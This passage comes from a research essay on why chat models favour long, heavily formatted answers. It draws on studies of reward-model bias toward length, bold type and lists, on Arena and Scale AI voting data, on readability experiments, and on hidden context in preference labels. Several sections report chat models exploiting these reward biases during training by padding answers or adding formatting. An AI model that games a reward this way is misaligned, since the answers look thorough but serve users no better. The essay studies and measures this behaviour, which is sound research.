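| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

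To calculate the fourth row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. In WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from the shift to longer answers. For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula that gave answers more reward the closer they were to a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as those trained with the reward model did.

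The judges in those contests were language models, which may also be biased toward length, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers won only 48 percent of the time on WebGPT and 52 percent on RLCD, although they were longer than the answers from the models trained on length. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the length target. Training on length may therefore have improved the content somewhat.

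The first two rows of the table are the best evidence that reward models overvalue length and formatting. The raters in WebGPT preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model had low confidence in its ranking of most training pairs. The pairs it ranked with high confidence were mostly those where it scored the longer answer higher, including many that it got wrong. It seems to have learned from a few easy examples to favour length much more strongly than the raters did.

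Newer reward models favor length less consistently. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with either a concise correct answer or a version of it more than twice as long. An older reward model did no better than chance at choosing the correct answer when it was concise, but much better when it was long. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer. Their makers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. On general prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length, for answers to the same prompt, was 0.10 across the five models, far below the 2023 figures, although the prompts and the models writing the answers were different.

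In chat, however, several reward models still favour long, formatted answers. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of answers from a public comparison site. In each pair, the user had chosen the shorter answer, although the other was at least 30 percent longer and had at least as much Markdown. Five reward models scored the user's choice higher 33 percent of the time on average, with a range of 20 to 51 percent.

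This figure is hard to interpret because the test contains only votes against the longer answer. If 60 percent of people preferred the longer answer in every such pair, a reward model that always ranked it first would match the majority every time but score zero, because the test includes only the votes of the other 40 percent.

The benchmark RM-Bench doesn't have this problem, because it fixes which answer is better and varies the style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer 92.8 percent of the time when that answer also had the more elaborate style, but only 52.4 percent when the worse answer did. The five models that Liu and colleagues tested averaged 53 percent accuracy in this harder setting overall, and 26 percent on chat prompts.

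Liu and colleagues also trained two small chat models with one of the five reward models. One chat model's answers grew from 274 to 331 words, while their quality, as rated by another language model, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. Developers still try to prevent this. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, includes a length penalty and puts the reward-model stage last to give the chat model less time to exploit the reward.

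### Bold type and lists

Zhang and colleagues extended this research from length to formatting. They first compared how often certain patterns appeared in the preferred and rejected answers of four preference datasets. These included public collections, votes by users of a live comparison site, and two sets labelled by GPT-4. Preferred answers were longer in all four, by 13 to 36 percent. Both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer answers with bold type and lists, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. The differences were smaller in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

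Such comparisons can't separate format from content, because a model that writes better answers may also use more lists. So Zhang and colleagues made 200 counterfactual pairs for each pattern by taking answers that contained it and removing only the pattern. An unbiased judge should choose each version about half the time. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the version with the pattern, counting ties as half.

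| Judge | Type | Bold | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | LLM judge | 99.25% | 88.75% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | model that compares two answers | 97% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX | reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX after retraining against other biases | 77.5% | 84% |
| ArmoRM | reward model that combines several ratings | 98% | 50.5% |
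| Zephyr | reward implied by a chat model's preference training | 37.5% | 50% |

With 200 pairs, chance alone would produce deviations of about 3.5 points from 50 percent. Six of the seven judges clearly favoured bold type, and Zephyr, which was trained on UltraFeedback, disfavoured it. Preferences for lists varied much more, and two judges had none. So the bias is common but depends on the judge's training data and design. The retraining that produced OffsetBias did not target formatting, but it reduced the preference for bold type and increased the preference for lists.

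The result for bold type is also easier to interpret than the one for lists. Removing the asterisks leaves a normal sentence, but removing the bullets from an answer drafted as a list can leave a row of fragments, so a judge may be right to prefer the bulleted version. It would be fairer to compare the list with a well-written paragraph that has the same content, but the two would then differ in wording as well.

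These percentages measure how often a judge prefers a pattern, not how much the pattern adds to the score. Shinoda and colleagues give an example in which FsfairX scores two explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, partly in bold, and includes a made-up "autumn hormone", while the other is short, plain and correct. The wrong answer scores −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468, a gap of 0.016, which corresponds to a preference probability of 50.4 percent. A reward model could prefer bold type in nearly every pair by margins this small, which would leave little to exploit in training.

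Wang and colleagues deleted formatting from 18,537 answers and measured how far the reward fell, in standard deviations. Deleting headings and bold type lowered it by 0.17, and deleting list markers lowered it by only 0.03. Deleting both lowered it by 0.49, 2.4 times the sum of the separate drops. List markers add almost nothing to an answer that already has plenty of headings and bold type, and the reward falls sharply only when all the formatting is removed. A test that removes one pattern at a time can therefore underestimate how much formatting as a whole raises the reward.

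### How a few hundred pairs create a bias

Zhang and colleagues next asked how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favour a pattern. They removed all examples with bold type or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. Then they added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the pattern and the rejected one was the same answer without it, and trained again.

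| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

Each column comes from separate training runs, with only bold pairs or only list pairs added. In this dataset, 0.7 percent is a few hundred pairs. Doubling the share of list pairs to 1.4 percent raised the preference for lists only slightly further, to 79.5 percent.

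The added pairs had such a strong effect partly because they differed only in the pattern, so the reward model could fit them only by giving points for it. The filtered data also contained no lists or bold type, so there were no examples to counter the bias. In ordinary preference data, lists occur in both preferred and rejected answers, and a few hundred one-sided pairs would probably have less influence. The experiment shows that a reward model can pick up a format bias from very little data, but it doesn't measure how much bias ordinary data contain.

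### From the reward model to the chat model

To test whether the bias carries over to chat models, Zhang and colleagues trained some with four of these reward models: the one trained on filtered data, one biased towards lists, one towards bold type, and one towards both. They started with a Llama 3 chat model that already used a lot of lists and bold type. It wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and they trained it by direct preference optimisation on the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt.

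All four resulting models used more bold type and more lists than the original, even when the reward model was trained on filtered data. The reward model that favoured bold type led to more bold type than the one trained on filtered data.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training with a version of Llama 3 that used less formatting to begin with. Methods that keep generating and scoring new answers as the model changes amplified the patterns more than training on a fixed set did. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the model used about as much formatting as after training on a fixed set of answers from 60,000 prompts, and further rounds increased it. This fits the argument that formatting is an easy way to raise the score, because each new batch of answers is another chance for training to reinforce whatever scores well.

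The increase with filtered data is harder to explain by the reward model overvaluing lists. That model chose the list version in 51 percent of the counterfactual pairs, so it had no measurable preference for lists. The covariance formula may explain the increase, because under it a feature spreads if it tends to occur in high-scoring answers, even if the feature itself doesn't raise the score. If the chat model's answers with lists are usually longer or more complete than its other answers, rewarding length or completeness will also produce more lists.

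Wang and colleagues found evidence that such side effects matter. When they based their forecasts only on the reward a reward model gave each pattern, the forecasts explained 50 percent of the response instead of 82 percent. Length accounted for most of the difference. So some of the growth in lists may come from a bias towards length, and some from good content that happens to be in lists.

### Why filtering was not enough

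The filtered data also made a worse reward model. Lists are so common that removing every pair with lists or bold type meant deleting 57 percent of the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the data and split the reward into two parts, a method that three of them had helped to develop for length bias:

total reward = quality part + format part

The total has to predict the raters' choices as usual. An additional term in the training objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

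|correlation of the quality part with the pattern count| − correlation of the format part with the pattern count

The pattern count is the number of bold words or list items. Training pushes the first correlation towards zero and the second towards one, so the format part absorbs whatever the raters seem to pay for formatting. One then scores answers with the quality part alone. (The paper names the format part here, which must be a slip, since the objective ties that part to formatting.)

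Bold type was rare in the data, and the correlation is undefined in a batch without any. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs that contained a pattern and left out the extra term for batches with none. The table compares the results. The last four columns show accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, excluding pairs in which only one answer had bold type or a list.

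| Training | Bold chosen | List chosen | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 89% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| pairs with patterns deleted | 49% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| reward in two parts | 50.5% | 53% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Splitting the reward removed nearly all of the measured bias with little or no loss of accuracy. Deleting the pairs removed it too, but accuracy fell in every category. In this comparison, the preference for bold type after deletion was 49 percent, so the 57.5 percent in the earlier experiment may have been partly due to chance.

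Zhang and colleagues also used a debiased reward model to re-rank eight existing chat models. All four models based on Llama fell, and all four based on GPT-4 or Claude rose. But a chat model trained with a reward model that scores counterfactual pairs neutrally would not necessarily use fewer lists, as the experiment with filtered data showed.

### From an average bias to lists in the wrong place

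Zhang and colleagues tested judges from 2024 or earlier, and companies do not publish the reward models behind their current products. The more recent studies show that open reward models can still favour formatting, but they can't show how large the bias is in the newest commercial chat models.

A more basic problem is that all these percentages are averages over many prompts. A reward model could score lists higher on average but still score prose higher for letters. A bias toward lists would put them into letters only if it outweighed whatever the reward model had learned about letters.

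Suppose a good judge would give a list 0.3 points more than prose in a bug report and 0.3 points less in a letter. A biased reward model adds the same bonus for lists everywhere. With a bonus of 0.2, a list in a letter still scores 0.1 below prose. With a bonus of 0.4, it scores 0.1 above. If the chat model starts out using lists in 20 percent of its letters and β is 0.1, training would lower that share to about 8 percent with the smaller bonus and raise it to about 40 percent with the larger one. Both reward models score lists higher than prose on average across the two situations, but only the one with the larger bonus makes the letters worse.

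The argument therefore needs evidence that reward models score lists too highly in situations where lists don't belong. Zhou and Li (2026) come closest to testing this in *RMGAP*. Drawing on Biber's work on register, they had language models write four answers to the same request that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, they had a model write a new prompt that made it the most suitable of the four. For a request to define armed robbery, a terse, formal answer went with a prompt for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a prompt for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

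A reward model that ignored the prompt and always gave the same answer the highest score would be right 25 percent of the time, because each answer is the best one for one prompt in four. The best of 24 reward models was right 49 percent of the time, about a third of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. So reward models take the prompt into account, but not reliably. One of the strongest scored 56 percent on chat prompts and 45 percent on writing prompts.

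This makes it more plausible that reward models favour misplaced lists, but doesn't establish it. The errors could go in any direction, and a reward model that sometimes chose a casual answer over a formal one would also lose points. To show that the errors favour lists, a study would need to compare equally good list and prose answers and report results separately for letters, conversation and other situations. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) at least separates requests that call for a list from those that don't.

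A format bias would not directly explain the grammar of chat models' texts, but Fein and colleagues also found a bias that goes beyond formatting. Reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to answers that were especially typical of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, though some were between 0.2 and 0.4. The study measured how predictable each answer was to different models, so it can't show which grammatical features, if any, affected the scores.

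## The view that people choose structured answers because they help

A reward model overrates lists only if it scores them higher than readers would, and readers might score them just as high. Most people who ask a chat model a question may want a full answer that they can scan for the part they need, and headings and bullets make scanning easier. On this view, models write as they do because preference training taught them the style that users keep choosing. The evidence comes from votes between pairs of answers and from experiments on how headings and lists affect reading.

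### Votes in people's own conversations

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, runs a chat application where registered users can talk to models from many companies. The application sometimes offers two answers to a user's latest message, one from their current model and one from another. Users can decline before seeing either answer. Otherwise, they vote for one, or mark both as good or both as bad, and only then learn which model wrote which. The conversation continues from the winning answer, so a careless vote can slightly worsen the user's own conversation.

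According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) shorter than its rival won 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. Assuming that an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect the vote, the remaining 13 percent were ties, and the longer answer won about 77 percent of the decided votes. These are raw rates, so they include any difference in quality between models that write long answers and models that don't.

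Models that often left out Markdown tended to rank lower. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not format their answers consistently, and Scale AI showed users the raw output. When Scale AI adjusted the ranking for Markdown, o3 rose from ninth to fifth of 13 models. When it adjusted for length, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave long answers, fell from fifth to tenth. But when it adjusted for length, Markdown and loading time together, o3 was ninth again, so missing Markdown can't be the whole reason for its low rank.

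Other things being equal, users favoured the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that something the analysis left out could be responsible. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since few people enjoy waiting. If it is right, the same unmeasured qualities may also account for some of the apparent preference for length and Markdown.

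### How style control works

A much larger collection of votes comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. In the 2024 post *Does style matter?*, LMSYS, the group that ran the site, introduced style control, a statistical adjustment that separates the effect of length and formatting on votes from the effect of which model answered.

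The site's ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with a fixed strength for each model in place of a reward for each answer. Style control adds four terms:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here σ is the logistic function, and the z values describe how far the two answers differ in length, lists, headings and bold type. A regression estimates the four γ coefficients and the models' strengths together from the votes. A model that wins mainly by writing long answers gets a lower strength, because the length term accounts for many of its wins.

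Each z starts as (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the counts for the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens gives 20/1020, or 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The values are then standardised, so a z of 1 means one standard deviation. If the standard deviation for length were 0.25, an invented figure, a 500-token answer would be one standard deviation longer than a 300-token answer, because 200/800 is 0.25.

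If two equally strong models give answers that differ only in length, by one standard deviation, the longer answer wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.249)), or about 56 percent. The table gives the same calculation for the other features. Its last column comes from *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 update by Chen, Chiang and colleagues that added emojis and emotional tone to the regression.

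| Feature | 2024 coefficient | Chance of winning with one standard deviation more | 2024 coefficient, length left out | 2025 coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 | 0.014 |

Length matters far more than formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, lists had a coefficient of 0.111, which corresponds to a win rate of almost 53 percent in an otherwise even contest. Adding length reduced that coefficient by nearly three quarters, so most of the apparent preference for lists comes from answers with lists being longer. An answer with one standard deviation more of all three kinds of formatting, but the same length, would win about 52 percent of the time.

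Voters may care more about formatting than these small coefficients suggest. If one answer has a list and the other has none, (a − b)/(a + b) equals 1 whether the list has two items or forty, so the regression can't show whether voters like short lists and dislike very long ones. The coefficients also measure the gain from having more formatting than a rival answer that probably has some already. Voters might care little about a tenth bullet point but still dislike an answer with none.

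In the 2025 update, a language model also labelled each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, before adjusting for other differences between the answers. "Neutral" meant calm and factual, much like the chat models' usual tone. If the votes reflect what users want, they support the models' usual headings and length more than they support the even tone.

### Later estimates and divided tastes

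Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of search models, because style affected votes differently there. The changelog runs to late October 2026 and gives no newer style coefficients.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a draft paper, gives more detailed estimates based on Arena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. Arena's regression assumes that every voter has the same taste for lists, while Caoui's model lets tastes differ between people and between prompts. The model assumes that individual tastes follow a bell curve around the average for a given prompt, and it estimates the centre and spread of that curve for each feature.

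For bullets, the average effect is 0.031, which is not reliably different from zero, and the standard deviation between people is 0.297. If preferences follow a bell curve with those values, about 54 percent of people would favour more bullets on a typical prompt and 46 percent fewer. The same calculation gives 56 percent for more bold type, 60 percent for a table and 74 percent for a longer answer, so length is the only one of these features with a large majority in favour.

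In Caoui's estimates, tastes in formatting differed more between people than between prompts, while the models' capabilities differed more between prompts. If these estimates are right, no single amount of formatting could satisfy everyone, even for one kind of request. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) make a related argument in *Personalized Benchmarking*, using the votes of 115 active Arena users, that average rankings overlook individual preferences.

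The effect of some features still depends heavily on the prompt. For questions that seek information or practical guidance, including a table raised an answer's appeal by about 0.3 to 0.4 on average. With a voter of average tastes, an answer that would otherwise win half the time would then win 58 to 60 percent of the time. For writing tasks, a table lowered appeal by about 0.1 on average, which would reduce the win rate to 47 percent. Lists and bold type also raised appeal most for information seeking and practical guidance, and bold type raised it for mathematics too.

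### What headings and lists do for readers

Votes record which answer people chose, but not whether the headings or bullets helped them. Researchers have tested that directly, without chat models, by giving readers the same text with and without such formatting.

In *Effects of Headings on Text Processing Strategies*, college students read a text on 12 topics and then recalled it. Half of them read a version with headings, and half were trained to build a mental outline as they read. Students who had the headings, the training or both remembered the topics and their organisation better than students who had neither. Headings may therefore give readers an outline they would otherwise have to build themselves.

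Lorch and Lorch, in *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization*, found that headings improved recall of unfamiliar topics but not of familiar ones. Headings also made readers more likely to include a topic in their summaries, mainly when the text discussed it only briefly. Headings can evidently call attention to something readers would otherwise pass over.

People also use headings to find things, as Timpany (2018) explains in *Typographic Emphasis of Headings*, a thesis on search. *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates* describes a case in which the European template for medicine leaflets put packaging and storage under one heading, and readers had trouble finding out how to store the medicine. The researchers therefore proposed separate subheadings. Many questions to chat models are similar, in that the user wants one fact or step from a longer explanation.

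The evidence on bullets is more mixed. Five experiments used health flyers, recipes and direct-mail letters that listed items either as bullets or within a paragraph. In three of them, bullets helped readers remember the items, although less so when the items were of different kinds. In two, readers of the bulleted version remembered less of the surrounding text. Readers rated the bulleted text more favourably in two of the experiments. Bullets seem to draw attention to the items and away from the text before and after them, which suits a recipe's ingredients better than a letter whose main request is in the last paragraph.

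Prose can give readers some of the same help as formatting. For example, a preview sentence such as "I will deal first with the cost and then with the date" introduces the topics in order. In one pair of experiments, readers remembered simple facts equally well with headings and with preview sentences. Both also helped readers outline a text, but headings were better for remembering the subtopics.

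*Communicating headings and preview sentences in text and speech* reports that both helped college students outline a printed text. When text-to-speech software read the text aloud, preview sentences still helped but headings did not, because the software failed to convey what the layout showed. A chat model that structures a spoken answer like a web page therefore loses much of the benefit that the structure has on a screen.

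Structure helps people find things in a longer text, remember how it is organised and learn about unfamiliar subjects. This supports the view for many ordinary questions, but much less for a short letter to one person, who already knows the subject and will probably read the letter from beginning to end.

### A benchmark for "Markdown awareness"

Some researchers assume that structure helps and score models on how much of it they produce. *MDEval* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines "Markdown awareness" as a model's ability to write well-structured Markdown without being told to. Its dataset has 20,000 prompts in English and Chinese on ten subjects, including economics and ethics.

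The model under test answers a prompt, and GPT-4o then rewrites the answer in Markdown to make it "more structured", keeping the content the same where possible. A program converts both versions to web code and keeps only the tags that mark paragraphs, headings, lists and so on. It then counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one set of tags into the other:

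score = 1 − number of changes / length of the longer set

Suppose GPT-4o rewrites a three-paragraph answer as a heading, a paragraph and a list with three items. Counting each tag as one symbol, the original has three tags and the rewrite has six, because the list has its own tag as well as one for each item. At most one paragraph tag can stay in place, so five changes are necessary and the score is 1 − 5/6, or 0.17, regardless of the quality of the original paragraphs.

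DeepSeek's V2 chat model scored 0.946, GPT-4o 0.865 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.569. Excluding ties, the scores agreed with human experts' choices between pairs of answers 84 percent of the time. Training on 1,600 answers from the best-rated model raised a weak model's score from 0.17 to 0.73.

The benchmark doesn't show that more structure is better in general, because its makers removed prompts for which Markdown seemed unnecessary. They also describe structured answers as the expected output, which makes the test circular. A model that used Markdown in every letter it wrote would lose no points, so a developer who trained for a high score would have no reason to preserve the model's ability to write plain prose when it's appropriate.

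### Whether the votes measure help

People may vote quickly and reward an answer for looking thorough, since long answers take time to read and neither site checks that voters read them. However, Caoui found that, after accounting for style, people favoured models that scored higher on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, so appearance doesn't fully explain the votes. For a voter with average tastes, a ten-point advantage on a 100-point index of these scores raised a model's chance of winning an otherwise even contest to about 58 percent. Practised skimmers also don't dominate Scale AI's data, since users with fewer than 20 comparisons cast 95 percent of the votes.

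The voters also judged answers to their own questions, so they knew details of the situation that other raters may lack. But they voted in a chat window, where someone might prefer a bulleted draft of an email and then regret the choice after pasting it into an email program. Their vote would still count in favour of the bullets.

Another objection is that the data are observational. No one assigned answers to be long or short at random, and longer answers often have more substance. LMSYS gives the example of working through a problem step by step, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Caoui accepts the same point and interprets the length coefficient as reflecting a taste for completeness as well as length. The model-strength terms in these regressions control for some models being better overall, but not for the same model answering some questions more fully than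 others.

Defenders of the view can partly accept this objection. If people choose long answers because they contain more, then the answers do help, and a developer who trains on those choices is right to lengthen them. Style control might even penalise thoroughness. This reading fits Singhal and colleagues' finding that LLM judges hardly favoured the longest of a model's answers. But this reply applies to the content of answers, not their layout, since a thorough answer can be written in paragraphs. Only controlled comparisons of the same content in different formats can show whether people would prefer it as a list.

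### What a list can leave out

Another objection is that lists make it easy to leave out the connections between ideas. Suppose a tenant's letter contains two bullets, "The boiler has been broken since May" and "I have not paid June's rent". The landlord can't tell whether the tenant is withholding rent because of the boiler or apologising for a separate problem. In a paragraph, the tenant would normally have to choose between "so" and "also", and that choice changes what the tenant is asking for.

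The blogger Dynomight criticises heavy formatting in the essay *The modern formatting addiction in writing*. In the comments, one reader admits to using bullets because they are easier than working out how one idea leads to the next, and says that transitions force a writer to state the relationship. Dynomight adds that even if ideas form a web rather than a line, people still have to read them in some order, and a good author takes responsibility for choosing it.

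Other readers disagreed. One, who writes business proposals, argued that prose makes it easier to hide a gap, such as a budget that nobody has thought through, while a separate section exposes it. Separate sections also let the finance department examine the costs without reading the rest. Dynomight linked to an essay that makes a similar case against prose and found parts of it thought-provoking. Dynomight had also ended the original post with a heavily formatted summary, expecting it to annoy or amuse people. Dynomight was disturbed to find that the summary might be good.

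The two sides have different kinds of text in mind. Headings do little harm to a proposal, because different people can check its parts separately. An argument or a request depends on how one statement supports another, and bullets make it easy to leave those connections out, although a writer can still put "because" in a bullet point.

Experiments on coherence give the objection some support, though they did not compare lists with prose. In *Beyond Readability*, researchers rewrote medical texts for patients to make them more coherent. The notes from a doctor's visit grew from 326 words to 1,219, yet readers understood the longer version better (p = .04). When a document about a clinical trial was rewritten, the median reader recalled slightly more, but readers made as many errors as with the original. If the longer notes helped because they spelled out connections, voters who choose longer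 answers may sometimes be choosing better explanations.

### Which requests the votes cover

Both sites collect far more questions than letters. In Scale AI's data, most prompts are factual questions, small talk or requests to generate text. Coding accounts for 12.4 percent and reasoning for 4 percent. Caoui had a language model sort the English-language Arena votes by topic:

| Kind of request | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
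|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 33.1% | 40.5% |
| Practical guidance | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| Writing | 23.3% | 14.1% |
| Coding | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| Mathematics | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Casual conversation | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Other | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The voters are not typical readers either. Nearly 89 percent of Scale AI's voters have a college degree, and Caoui describes Arena's as researchers, engineers and other early adopters. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from some ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons. Those chats have longer and harder prompts and more coding, so the votes may be even weaker evidence about personal letters.

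In the 2025 votes, almost 60 percent of requests were for information or practical guidance, where tables, lists and bold type helped most. Another 14 percent were for writing, where a table tended to lose votes. An average over all requests can therefore favour tables even if most people would rather not have one in a letter. User preference can explain why structured answers are so common, but it does not by itself explain the bullets in Sam's letters.

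## The view that answers are judged without knowing the situation

Many requests to a chat model don't mention what the answer is for. Someone who asks how to renew a passport may want to follow the steps or paste the answer into a letter to a grandparent. The right register depends on the purpose, but raters usually see only a prompt and two answers, and the reward model receives nothing more. On this view, a preference label reflects what suits people on average across the situations behind a prompt, and training then applies that average to everyone. The argument holds even if the reward model fits its data perfectly and every rater judges carefully.

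### From a pooled preference to a uniform style

Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 percent of the people who send the passport prompt want steps to follow, and prefer a list to prose 80 to 20. The other 30 percent will paste the text into a personal letter, and prefer prose 90 to 10. If the labels come from both groups in proportion, the share that favours the list is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

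The best-fitting reward gap is then about 0.36, and with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a list by about 38. A model that used lists half the time before training uses them about 97 percent of the time afterward. Because both groups send the same prompt, the letter-writers also get a list about 97 percent of the time.

If the reward model also received the situation, the same preferences would give a gap of 1.39 in favour of the list for people who want steps and 2.20 in favour of prose for the letter-writers. The trained model would then almost always write lists for the first group and prose for the second. People would get the format they prefer 83 percent of the time, compared with about 59 percent when the situation is hidden. But when the model has only the prompt, a list is the best single choice, so favouring lists is not a training error.

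If letter-writers made up more than 43 percent of the senders, the average would favour prose, and the people who wanted steps would get paragraphs. The argument therefore predicts a single style for each prompt, but that style can differ between prompts. To explain why lists are so common, its defenders have to add that most prompts come mainly from people who want something to scan. The Arena votes make that plausible, since most of the 2025 requests were for information or practical guidance.

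Users who vote on answers to their own questions know what they need, and only the reward model lacks that information. Paid raters who judge other people's prompts also lack it, so they have to guess. If they all imagine the typical sender of the passport prompt, who wants steps, the list gets 80 percent of the labels instead of 59 percent, and the letter-writers' preferences don't appear in the data.

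### What a majority of votes leaves out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects people's feedback but does not reach the reward model "hidden context". It gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

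The loss goes unnoticed because every vote counts the same, however much is at stake. Suppose a list saves ten seconds for each person who prefers it and adds a minute of reformatting for each person who doesn't. With 59 percent in favour, people lose about 19 seconds on average when they get lists, but most still vote for them.

When there are more than two kinds of answer, the reward model ranks them by their average probability of beating the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this assuming unlimited data and an equal chance of comparing any pair of answers. A voting rule called the Borda count uses the same principle, which can favour an answer that is nobody's first choice.

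For example, suppose that a third of the people who send a prompt want a list, a third want a paragraph for a letter and a third want something to read aloud. All of them would accept an even-toned reference article as second best, and none has a preference between the remaining two. The reference article then beats each alternative two-thirds of the time, while each of the other styles wins 44 percent of its comparisons. If all four styles are equally likely initially and β is 0.1, the trained model writes the reference article more than 99 percent of the time. Averaging could therefore explain the all-purpose tone of chat models as well as their lists, if people in different situations share a second choice.

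Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training reward models to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. They tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the range showed where the two criteria conflicted. A wide range for a list could similarly signal that the chat model should ask what the answer is for.

### Giving judges the missing context

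Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested whether judgements change when judges know more about the user. They first estimated how often prompts leave out something important by having GPT-4o label 3,580 prompts from five collections used to test chat models. Most of the prompts came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o could give a prompt more than one label, and it labelled 76 percent open-ended, 19 percent subjective, 18 percent incomplete and 2 percent ambiguous.

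The first figure overstates the problem. "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" is open-ended, but one summary might suit most people who ask. A better estimate is 53 percent, the share of prompts (1,881 of 3,580) that three language models all judged to need more context.

For those prompts, language models wrote the missing context as follow-up questions with possible answers, as if the chat model had asked the user before replying. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question is whether the user has hypertension. Others are about the user's expertise or purpose, the intended audience, or the tone, length and format of the answer. Each prompt had about nine questions on average, and GPT-4o chose a consistent set of answers to them. When 251 people checked a sample of 154 prompts, they considered about 76 percent of the questions important and about 90 percent of the answer sets realistic.

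Malaviya and colleagues then compared three pairs of models in three settings:

1. Neither the models nor the judges receive the context, as in most evaluations.
2. Only the judges receive it.
3. Both the models and the judges receive it.

Three people compared the answers to each of 100 prompts for every pair of models in every setting, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Five LLM judges also compared the answers. The second setting is the best test of the argument because it differs from the first only in what the judges know. In both, the models write their answers without context.

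Context raised agreement between judges by about 3 to 10 points. The increase was significant in every case for the LLM judges, but in only one of six for people. Agreement here is the average share of judges who side with the majority, so it is high even when people guess. Three people choosing at random between two answers would score 75 percent, or 63 percent if they also called a tie a third of the time. The human raters scored 66 to 71 percent without context and 71 to 76 percent with it, so they still disagreed a lot.

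The procedure may also have produced some of the increase in agreement. People who received the context had to check each answer against every point in it before giving an overall preference, and the LLM judges had instructions to choose the answer that satisfied more points. Judges who share a checklist tend to agree more, whether or not they understand the situation better.

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model won, with the first-named model's share first. The rest were ties.

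| Models | Judges | No context | Judges only | Models and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | people | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | LLM judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | people | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | LLM judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | people | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | LLM judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

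When only the judges received the context, the LLM judges reversed two of the three rankings and broke a near-tie in the third, while the human raters kept the same favourite in all three pairs. The human raters reversed their ranking in two pairs only after the models had also received the context and written different answers. Each human result rests on at most 100 prompts, so chance could move a share by about ten points. These results are fairly good evidence that missing context changes the verdicts of LLM judges, which many developers use to label training data, but much weaker evidence that it changes people's verdicts.

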